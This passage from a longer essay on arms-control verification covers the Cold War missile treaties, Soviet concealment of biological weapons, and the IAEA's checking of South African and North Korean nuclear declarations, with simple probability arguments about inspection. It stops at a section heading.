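Later evidence also supports Gallagher. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true figure at about zero. By the late 1960s, they write, monitoring had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963. Yet the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades and did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996, so better instruments were evidently not enough. Still, the negotiators in 1963 did not have the later data, and Richards and Zavales believe that the apparent weakness of seismology did much to prevent a full ban.

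The treaty that the two sides and Britain signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It did not mention verification, because each side expected to detect forbidden tests from outside the other's territory.

### What satellites could count

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) followed the same approach. In 1972 they produced a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles and an interim agreement freezing the number of launchers for long-range missiles. A missile silo takes months to dig and can't be moved, so satellites can photograph it repeatedly. According to a State Department account reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the two sides looked for ways to check compliance without entering each other's territory. They settled on national technical means, such as satellites, and each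 promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons from them.

Neither side therefore had to declare much, so long as it did not hide what it had. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the talks, recalled at a 1994 conference that his side never gave a figure for its own nuclear arms, but waited for the Americans to name one and then agreed or disagreed. In the conference transcript, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch 1994), he adds that he and his colleagues in the foreign ministry knew very little about the forces they were negotiating over. He exaggerated about the figures, since the unratified SALT II treaty of 1979 came with an agreed table of each side's weapons. But his account shows that a government can negotiate limits for years through diplomats who know too little about its weapons to declare them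 accurately.

Relying on satellites restricted what the two sides could limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains that the SALT agreements counted launchers because satellites could detect them, whereas counting warheads would have required inspections that Moscow refused. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. By 1990 each had 10,000 to 11,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers.

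### Telling two missiles apart

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first Soviet-American arms treaty to allow inspectors onto each side's territory. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Each side had to list its missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors then visited the bases to check the lists. The Soviet side had 1,752 missiles to be counted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. A Soviet official reported that American teams carried out 108 inspections in the first six weeks, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

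The treaty banned the SS-20, among other missiles, which carried three warheads. It allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union was also building, because its range was 10,500 km. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, although the Soviet Union declared that they were not interchangeable. The SS-25 travelled on a truck in a sealed canister, and the Americans worried that some of those canisters might hold SS-20s. Opening a canister would have shown the Americans which missile it held, but it would also have let them see a new Soviet missile.

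The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* recounts how the two sides found a difference between the missiles that inspectors could measure from outside the canister. The SS-25 had one warhead and the SS-20 had three. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons that pass through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern of neutrons from one. An inspector could hold a detector against the closed canister and check whether the reading fitted an SS-25, without learning from it how the warhead or the missile worked. This method is about as close as any treaty has come to escaping the transparency-security tradeoff, although an SS-20 refitted with a single warhead might have passed.

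The Americans also watched the factory that such missiles would have to come from, at Votkinsk in the Urals, which had assembled the SS-20 and now assembled the SS-25. The treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gates of one such plant, and the Soviet inspectors were at Magna in Utah. At Votkinsk the Americans installed CargoScan, a machine that made images of missiles inside their railcars. In March 1990 the two sides quarrelled over its use, and a railcar carrying an intercontinental missile left the plant during the dispute. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) calls this a rare low point for the treaty. Within weeks, technicians changed the procedures to meet Soviet concerns, and the imaging began. The two governments could fix such problems because they had inspectors on the spot and officials whose job was to talk to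 each other.

### START and New START

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, applied these methods to both sides' long-range forces and cut each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. The Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness* lists 16 types of inspection and 152 types of notification under the treaty. Every six months, each side gave the other the numbers, locations and technical details of its weapons, with photographs and site plans. After a test flight, it also handed over tapes of the telemetry (measurements a missile transmits in flight) and explained how to read them.

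Mobile missiles were a harder problem. Satellites had trouble finding them, so the Americans wanted to ban them and the Soviet Union wanted to keep them, since a missile that an enemy cannot find will survive a surprise attack. Showing their exact positions at all times would have made them useless as a deterrent. Acton (2012) makes the wider point in *Transparency and Strategic Stability* that more openness does not automatically bring more security. The Americans instead counted the missiles as they left Votkinsk, so they knew how many there were but not where each one was.

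New START, which came into force in February 2011, had simpler rules. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and its owner had to notify the other side, usually within five days, when it moved to another base, went in for repair or left service. The other side could then use satellites or inspectors to check, for example, that a bomber was at the airfield listed in the notice.

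Each side could conduct up to 18 inspections a year. In the most demanding kind, the hosts had to declare how many warheads each missile at the base carried before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose to examine. The hosts could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. If the hosts said that an object on the missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a neutron detector. If five of 50 missiles at a base carried more warheads than declared, one random choice would have a 10% chance of finding one of them, and ten independent choices would have a 65% chance of finding at least one.

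By early 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. In their last full exchange, for 1 September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, and the United States declared 1,420 on 659. These figures did not cover the whole of either arsenal, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry and did not count short-range weapons or warheads in storage.

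### A radar and a missile

Two disputes show what happens when one side makes a statement the other thinks is false. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 missile defence treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could help to guide a nationwide defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

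Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Satellites could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, but not its intended use. In 1987 the Soviet government let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished building, but this did not end the argument. In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the government took it down. The usual explanation for the violation is that building in the far north, where the treaty would have allowed the radar, was slower and more expensive.

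The false denial did limited harm to arms control. The United States signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 while still accusing Moscow of lying about the Krasnoyarsk radar, because it could check the missile ban separately. But in 1988 it said it would not conclude a treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviet Union had dealt with the radar. START I followed two years after the Soviet admission.

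The second dispute ended differently. From 2014 the State Department reported every year that Russia was breaking the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, a finding set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). Russia at first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. When the Americans publicly named the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was 480 km, just under the treaty's limit.

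Range is much harder to see than the number of warheads. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist quoted in The Moscow Times (2017), thought that Russia's new missile, the 9M729, probably looked the same as a permitted naval missile and used the launcher of a permitted army one. The treaty also allowed tests of sea-based missiles from fixed launchers on land. American intelligence officials said that Russia had exploited this rule by testing the 9M729 at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001. When Russia showed foreign officers the missile's canister and launcher in January 2019, the Americans stayed away, saying that seeing a parked missile would not prove how far it could fly.

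Publishing flight data would have revealed how the United States watched Russian test ranges, so for years it gave the public few details to support its accusation, and some allies were slow to accept it. Russia meanwhile complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, giving the 9M729 as its reason, though American officials also wanted to be free to match China, which the treaty did not bind. Ukraine has since reported that Russia fired the missile at it repeatedly in 2025, and that one flew more than 1,200 km. If that is right, Russia's stated range of 480 km was false.

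Russia also had a stronger motive to cheat on the INF Treaty than the Soviet Union did in 1987. Russia Matters' *Medium-range Soviet ballistic missile RSD-10 Pioneer (NATO name SS-20 Saber)* traces Russian discontent with the treaty to the years after 2002, when Russia's leaders believed they had fallen behind the West in Europe. The treaty's inspections had ended by then, as planned.

### The end of the exchange

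New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022. On 21 February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Vladimir Putin said it was absurd to let Americans inspect Russian bases when, as he claimed, the West was helping Ukraine attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base that winter. Putin did not say that the American figures were wrong. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the war had made the same access more dangerous to Russia.

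Russia promised to stay within the limits but stopped sending data and notifications. The United States published one more total, 1,419 deployed warheads as of March 2023, and invited Russia to do the same. Russia did not, and the United States then withheld most of its own data and notifications. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024. American officials could check Russian declarations by inspection until March 2020, and they still received the declarations until early 2023. After that they had to estimate Russia's total, and their estimates were not precise enough to confirm a small excess.

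In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections or a return to the exchange of data, and the two governments had not formally agreed to it when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The expiry ended the last obligation either country had to declare its long-range forces.

The two sides also have older agreements that did not depend on New START. One, from 1988, requires each to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and both said in 2023 that they would keep observing it. This notice reduces the risk of mistaking a test for an attack, but it gives no information about the size of an arsenal. In checking arsenal size, each side is roughly back where it was in 1972. It can count silos, submarines and bombers from above, but it has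 no direct way to count the warheads on the other's missiles.

### Shared interest or disclosure

A sceptic could argue that disclosure played only a small part in this cooperation. The two sides, on this view, agreed to limits because each could already destroy the other and neither expected to win a race, and they exchanged data because they had already decided to cooperate. A good deal of evidence supports this. At Vladivostok in 1974 they accepted equal ceilings of 2,400 missiles and bombers, once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Gallagher (2011), in *International Security on the Road to Nuclear Zero*, describes the purpose of Cold War arms control as stabilising deterrence between two roughly equal powers. Small lies also mattered little when arsenals were so large, since a side with 6,000 warheads does not become vulnerable because its rival has hidden 50.

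Inspection may also persuade mainly those who are already inclined to believe. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, published in the Los Angeles Times in 1988, made this argument about the INF Treaty. If inspectors found nothing, Americans who trusted Moscow would be reassured, and those who did not would conclude that it had hidden the evidence. The article held that the Soviet Union's real reason not to cheat was that it had little to gain. The order of events also fits this view. The Luxembourg Forum's article maintains that real trust comes only from maximum openness, yet it credits START I partly to the fact that Reagan and Gorbachev had already improved relations. In 2023 Russia left a still-workable verification system because the relationship had collapsed.

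The test-ban talks are harder for the sceptic to explain, because Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all apparently wanted a comprehensive ban but agreed to ban only the tests they could check from outside the testing country. Public fear of fallout gave them another reason to stop atmospheric tests, so the ability to check may not fully explain which tests they banned. But missile limits followed the same pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union had rough parity from the 1970s, and as long as they relied on satellites they could limit launchers but not the total number of warheads. They capped that total only when each let the other's inspectors look at its missiles.

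Talks about verification can also change what the parties believe. According to *The politics of verification* (*Science and Global Security*, 1993), nuclear testing negotiations between 1982 and 1990 changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance, even though some officials used technical doubts to delay a full ban.

By the 1990s, the parity on which the sceptic's argument rests depended partly on treaty limits that each side could verify. When the Soviet Union broke up, its long-range forces were ageing and Russia could not afford to replace them. According to a Luxembourg Forum article, those forces fell from about 10,000 warheads to about 7,000 before START I came into force in December 1994, while American forces hardly changed. The treaty then required the United States to reduce its forces too, and gave Russia the means to check that it had. The article is a Russian defence of START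 I against critics at home, but the figures support its case.

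## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a treaty without inspection

On 10 April 1972, about six weeks before they signed the SALT I agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a class of weapons but provides for no inspections. Satellite images could show missile silos but not what a laboratory was growing, so each government had to take the other's word. Soviet leaders had by then approved a secret programme that would violate the treaty until the Soviet Union dissolved.

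### A ban that depends on purpose

The convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. They may still hold dangerous organisms, in types and amounts that they can justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", such as making vaccines. The same stock of an organism can therefore be legal or illegal depending on what the state intends to do with it, whereas a limit on missiles applies regardless of intention.

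Britain proposed the treaty, and President Nixon's decision in November 1969 to give up American biological weapons helped it succeed. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors for years. The United States had concluded that biological weapons had little military use, so it was probably less worried about cheating. A state that suspects a violation may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation.

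### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s some defence ministry officials thought the programme was achieving little. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how leading biologists helped to revive it. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West, and these scientists knew that the surest way to fund their field was to tell the leadership that genetic engineering would produce new weapons and that the Americans were already working on them. The Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the programme at the end of 1971.

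Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be a civilian supplier of medicines and vaccines but reported to a directorate of the General Staff. The Soviet Union already had a large civilian biotechnology industry, so more laboratories and factories of the same kind attracted little notice. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites under Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a slightly higher figure of five military sites and nearly 50 institutes under civilian cover. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former second-in-command, told the US Congress in 1998 that more than 60,000 people had worked in the programme, but the military archives that could confirm his figure are closed.

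At least seven or eight of the plants existed to start mass production if a major war approached, so an inspector visiting one in peacetime might have found no weapons.

Because the programme was illegal, the Soviet government classified it more highly than its nuclear weapons. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners about strategy, and Zilinskas notes that the word "biological" does not appear in the two resulting volumes. Many of the diplomats who assured other countries of Soviet compliance may have believed what they were saying, because very few civilian officials knew of the programme.

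### Tainted meat

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, a city in the Urals with a military microbiology site. Officials blamed meat from infected animals, and Moscow repeated this when the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980. The story was believable because livestock in the region did catch anthrax and people can get it from meat. The KGB removed the hospital records, and the treaty gave outsiders no right to visit. When Soviet doctors presented their account in the United States in 1988, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and prominent opponent of biological weapons, found it plausible.

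The story held for 13 years, until May 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by Meselson then went to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Two local pathologists had hidden autopsy tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. Outsiders could have settled the question much earlier if they had been able to reach the city and talk to its doctors.

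In the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* made the charge publicly and was right about the programme. But it also accused Moscow of supplying toxins to its allies in South-East Asia, and Meselson and other scientists identified the yellow spots that witnesses had reported there as bee droppings. Readers without access to secret intelligence could not easily tell the sound accusation from the weak one.

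### The defectors and the closed laboratories

The Soviet government's wider claim, that it had no offensive programme, lasted about 17 years from the treaty's entry into force in March 1975. Western governments stopped giving Moscow the benefit of the doubt in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October and Zilinskas to March. In March 1990 the United States and Britain jointly asked Moscow to end the programme, and their leaders and officials raised it as many as 15 times over the next 16 months. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

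During the same months, Gorbachev was letting American inspectors count missiles under the INF Treaty and preparing to sign START I. His denials about biological weapons could mean that he was honest only where others could check. They could just as easily reflect fear of a break with his generals, since Leitenberg also describes him as losing control of the country and being lied to by his own military. In January 1991, Gorbachev let a British and American team visit four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts admitted nothing, and the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived.

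Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year, under American pressure, Yeltsin admitted that the offensive programme had existed and had continued until March. He promised to abolish it and to dismiss the officers who had run it, but they kept their jobs. After more defections, the United States and Britain concluded that the work was still continuing. In September they got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which it promised them access to its military biological laboratories.

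Teams from the three countries visited some non-military sites in 1993 and 1994, including some in the United States and Britain, but the countries never agreed on rules for visiting military sites. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for dragging out the talks until they ended in 1996. American and European aid programmes gained more access by paying to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work. Three military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and returned to saying that all Soviet work had been defensive.

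### Whether Moscow believed that Washington was cheating

Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had all attended KGB briefings on a secret American biological weapons programme, which did not exist. The United States had destroyed its stocks in front of journalists. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured a former American weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre, but he complained that the visit was superficial.

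The visit could not have proved much to a suspicious visitor. The American statement about the laboratory was correct, but Soviet officials doubted that it was complete. They suspected that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. Suppose an official thought the work was as likely to have moved as to have stopped. If an honest United States would certainly show him the old laboratory, and a cheating one would do so nine times in ten because it had nothing left there to hide, the tour would lower his suspicion only from 50% to 47%.

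The United States had also encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological work, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that a secret American weapons programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year, shortly before the Soviet leadership approved the expansion of its own biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged in their 2012 book that these messages may have strengthened an existing belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the messages had not affected the decision. He also notes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never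 mention them, but this is weak evidence because those papers date from 15 years or more after the decision.

Fuller disclosure might have changed some minds. Alibek wrote that he believed in the American programme until December 1991, when he visited four American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that it had ended. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that said the opposite. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the truth all along, while the people below them heard only what justified the Soviet programme. Good evidence in 1971 might have helped the sceptics in the defence ministry, who could not disprove claims of an American lead.

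Proof of American restraint might not have stopped the programme, however. Zilinskas argues that its military appeal was that it provided weapons rivals did not know about and could not defend against. If so, the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma in which reassurance alone would not help, because such proof would have made Soviet cheating more attractive.

### Telling a weapon from a vaccine

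In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two features of a technology to explain why some weapons are harder to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Low distinguishability means that monitors need more access to detect cheating, and high integration means that this access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

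| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects | Warships: limits possible with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants: limits possible with intrusive inspection | Biotechnology since 1953: "dead zone" |

Missiles moved into the top left cell of the table when the superpowers began putting them in silos, which look nothing like the launch pads used for space rockets. Biotechnology has stayed at the bottom of the table. Daley gives the example of a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, there may be no level of access to such a building that supports a deal.

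INF inspectors avoided a similar problem by measuring neutrons through a closed canister. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article by Vaynman, argues that states accept monitoring more readily when they can limit what it collects and confirm that it collected nothing else. That is difficult in a drug factory, because a sample that proves a vessel is harmless may also contain the company's most valuable product.

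Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and placed five in the dead zone for at least part of their history. The only arms control agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacked the means to verify compliance. Their sorting is open to question. They count chemical technology as having few other uses because armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units, even though chemistry is used throughout the economy, and they describe biological weapons in much the same way. Yet the chemical weapons treaty provides for inspectors and the biological one does not. This difference may owe more to distinguishability, since a biological programme can rely on idle factories instead of stockpiles, as the Soviet one partly did, leaving inspectors less to find.

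### The failed protocol and the talks of 2026

The deception did little damage to missile agreements. The United States and Britain made most of their complaints in private, and the United States signed START I in July 1991 while Gorbachev was still denying the programme. The deception had more effect on biological arms control. It showed that a promise without inspection could not be relied on, and in 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected cheating. But the visits of 1991 had shown that trained inspectors, even with a defector's help, could visit a weapons site and leave without an admission or clear proof.

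On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It said the protocol would not make cheating much easier to detect and would put commercial secrets and defensive research at risk. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, report that few states had expected the United States to reject the negotiations as well as the text. Daley points out that disputes over export controls had also held back the talks. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen restrictions on trade in biological equipment, but Western governments refused to give them up.

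That September, journalists revealed that the United States had been running secret defensive projects and leaving them out of its yearly declarations to other treaty members. American officials considered the projects legal, but another state could not have confirmed this from outside. A conference to review the treaty then broke up without agreement. *Return to Geneva* (Pearson, 2002) records that it adjourned on 7 December for almost a year.

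Verification returned to the formal agenda only in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. By late August 2026, they had agreed or provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could collapse if members failed to resolve the remaining disputes.

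The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Agreement by the session's planned end on 11 December would not immediately create one, because the draft's passages on verification only set out what further talks might cover.

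## South Africa and North Korea, one true nuclear declaration and one false

Nuclear inspectors have a treaty right of access, which the teams that toured Biopreparat in 1991 did not. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the figures. South Africa submitted its first declaration on 30 October 1991 and North Korea on 4 May 1992. North Korea's was false. South Africa's was true as far as inspectors could ever determine, though it omitted a weapons programme that the treaty did not require it to mention.

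### Six bombs taken apart in secret

South Africa decided in 1974 to build a small nuclear arsenal. By 1989 it had six bombs and the core of a seventh, all of a simple type that fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. F. W. de Klerk became president that September, and in February 1990 he ordered officials to dismantle the bombs. Workers melted down the uranium and returned the last of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state nuclear agency, on the night of 5 September 1991. South Africa had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July, and its inspection agreement took effect ten days after the last delivery.

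The October declaration listed the uranium but not the bombs it had come from. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran the Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, argued that the treaty applies only from the day a state joins, so South Africa had no duty to reveal a programme it had already ended. Officials also feared that an admission would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, and political strife at home made disclosure harder.

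The inspectors soon had suspicions. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations recorded by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), the team leader, Demetrius Perricos, recalls that there was far too much enriched uranium to be fuel for South Africa's research reactor. In 1992 the team asked to see a military site in the Kalahari desert and found a corrugated-iron building, which their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. South Africa had dug two shafts there for nuclear tests and, by Stumpf's account, covered one with a corrugated-iron shed in 1987. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence of nuclear testing at the site. That was accurate, since South Africa had abandoned the shafts before using them, but the report did not indicate what they were for.

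De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*, he said, "South Africa's hands are clean." He may have had little choice. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), written the next day, judged that press reports and outside scrutiny had "probably forced de Klerk's hand". Perricos says the inspectors would otherwise have had to announce the programme themselves.

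South Africa's 17 months of silence left inspectors with less evidence. In the week before the speech, officials finished destroying most of the programme's secret papers. When inspectors came to examine the weapons work in April, they found only brief handwritten lists of the parts taken from the deliverable bombs, and nothing on the dismantling of the first device, which South Africa had built for a demonstration. Kelley (2023), the American weapons engineer who checked the bomb programme for the IAEA, makes preserving evidence the first lesson of the case in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Bomb designs are dangerous to keep, and the inspectors themselves wanted the remaining papers destroyed after they had finished with them, but an earlier admission would have let them read the other papers before officials destroyed those. The silence also helped North Korea in its own dispute with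 the IAEA. North Korea cited South Africa's hidden bombs as proof that the agency treated states unequally, according to the India Environment Portal's *US, IAEA flayed for double standards*.

### Fifteen years of records

The hardest question was whether South Africa had made more highly enriched uranium than it declared. In principle, inspectors could answer it by subtraction. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small product stream with more uranium-235 and a large waste stream with less, so any uranium-235 that went in and is not in the waste should be in the product.

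But the operators had thought the waste nearly worthless and had never measured it properly. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) gives its average uranium-235 content as 0.456%, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. For about 371 tonnes of waste, that is a standard error of 263 kg of uranium-235 and a 95% margin of 526 kg. From South African statements, Cochran inferred that the declared stock was 88 to 105 kg less than the calculated amount, a difference of about two bombs' worth. The shortfall could have been hidden uranium or bad measurement.

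The inspectors therefore turned to the plant's records. The rules required South Africa to keep five years of them, but it had kept 15. The team rebuilt the plant's whole history with hand calculators and checked that its output matched its shutdowns, its transfers of material and, from 1980, its use of electricity. The FBI and other agencies dated samples of the paper and ink. One inspector told PNNL that he never doubted the records, because he came to recognise the habits of the people who had written them and did not think anyone could fake them. The team also compared the numbers on surviving bomb parts with the logbooks kept when each weapon was built.

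This work narrowed the gap enough that ordinary errors in old records could explain it. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have made about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared, and found "no indication" that any sensitive weapon parts remained in usable form. By then, inspectors had carried out more than 150 inspections in the country. South Africa had invited them to go, in Stumpf's words, "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", and had ruled out only questions about foreign suppliers and about the aircraft or missiles that might have carried the bombs. Such openness was less risky for South Africa than for most states in Coe and Vaynman's model, because South Africa had already scrapped the weapons that inspectors might have learned about.

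People without the same access had less reason to be satisfied. Cochran, working from public figures, wrote that only South Africa knew whether the missing uranium was in the waste. A decade later the government still had not published the size of its stock, and Cirincione (2004) warned in *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* that doubts would last until it did. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use, although Kelley describes the later work as an accounting problem and not a sign of concern about new weapons.

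### A hundred grams of plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but brought its inspection agreement into force only in April 1992, nearly five years late. It then declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, much too little for a bomb. It said workers had extracted the plutonium in a single operation in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon.

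Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets for handling plutonium. The North Koreans readily agreed to this. The former inspectors in PNNL's recordings think the North Koreans did not know how much a laboratory could by then learn from a wipe. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three ways the results contradicted the declaration.

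One was the age of the plutonium. Fresh plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which slowly turns into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. Of every 100 atoms of plutonium-241, about five change within one year, nine within two and 14 within three. If there had been only one operation, all the samples should have given the same date, but they pointed to 1989, 1990 and 1991.

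The plutonium also did not match the waste. If both came from the same fuel, they should contain the same proportions of plutonium-239, 240 and 241, but the share of plutonium-240 differed. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, compared them to two gloves that do not fit. These proportions also depend on how long fuel has been in a reactor and how hard the reactor has run. They implied that the fuel had received more radiation than North Korea claimed, which would have produced more plutonium.

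North Korea replied that waste from an experiment in 1975 had got into the same tank. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the glove boxes. American satellite photographs then raised further suspicions by showing what looked like two waste stores near the plant. Shortly before inspections began, North Korea had disguised one with earth and landscaping and hidden the lower storey of the other by piling soil around it. Inspectors had already visited the second building but had seen only its upper floor.

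Waste from those stores could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. It refused access, saying that both sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on another country's spying. On 9 February 1993 Blix asked for a special inspection, under the agency's rarely used right to visit undeclared places. He later offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets if inspectors could still take samples. On 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

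### Why refuting is easier than confirming

North Korea's declaration had many consequences that inspectors could test, and one clear failure was enough to show that it was false. No number of passed tests can prove a declaration true, because the state could still be hiding something that nobody has tested. Suppose an inspector thinks a state is as likely to be honest as not, that an honest state passes every check, and that a careful cheat passes each one 80% of the time. One passed check raises the inspector's confidence that the state is honest from 50% to only 56%. Ten raise it to 90% and 20 to 99%, but a single failure at any point reduces it to zero.

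Repeated checks add this much only if they are independent, as South Africa's largely were. Different people had written its papers over many years for different purposes, so a forger would have had to make them all agree.

Honest states also fail checks. South Africa's shortfall of about 100 kg was roughly a thousand times as large as North Korea's whole declared stock of plutonium. The shortfall did not disprove South Africa's declaration, because the possible error was at least five times as large. North Korea's samples contained only traces, but laboratories could measure their proportions precisely. A single measurement can refute a declaration only if the mismatch is much larger than the measurement error.

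Disproving North Korea's declaration did not show inspectors how much plutonium the country had. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) could state only that North Korea might have additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". If the extra material came from an old research reactor, it was at most a few tens of grams. If it came from the Yongbyon reactor, intelligence estimates were 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or two bombs. To find out which, inspectors would have needed the operating records and free access that South Africa had given them.

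### A freeze that left the past unexplained

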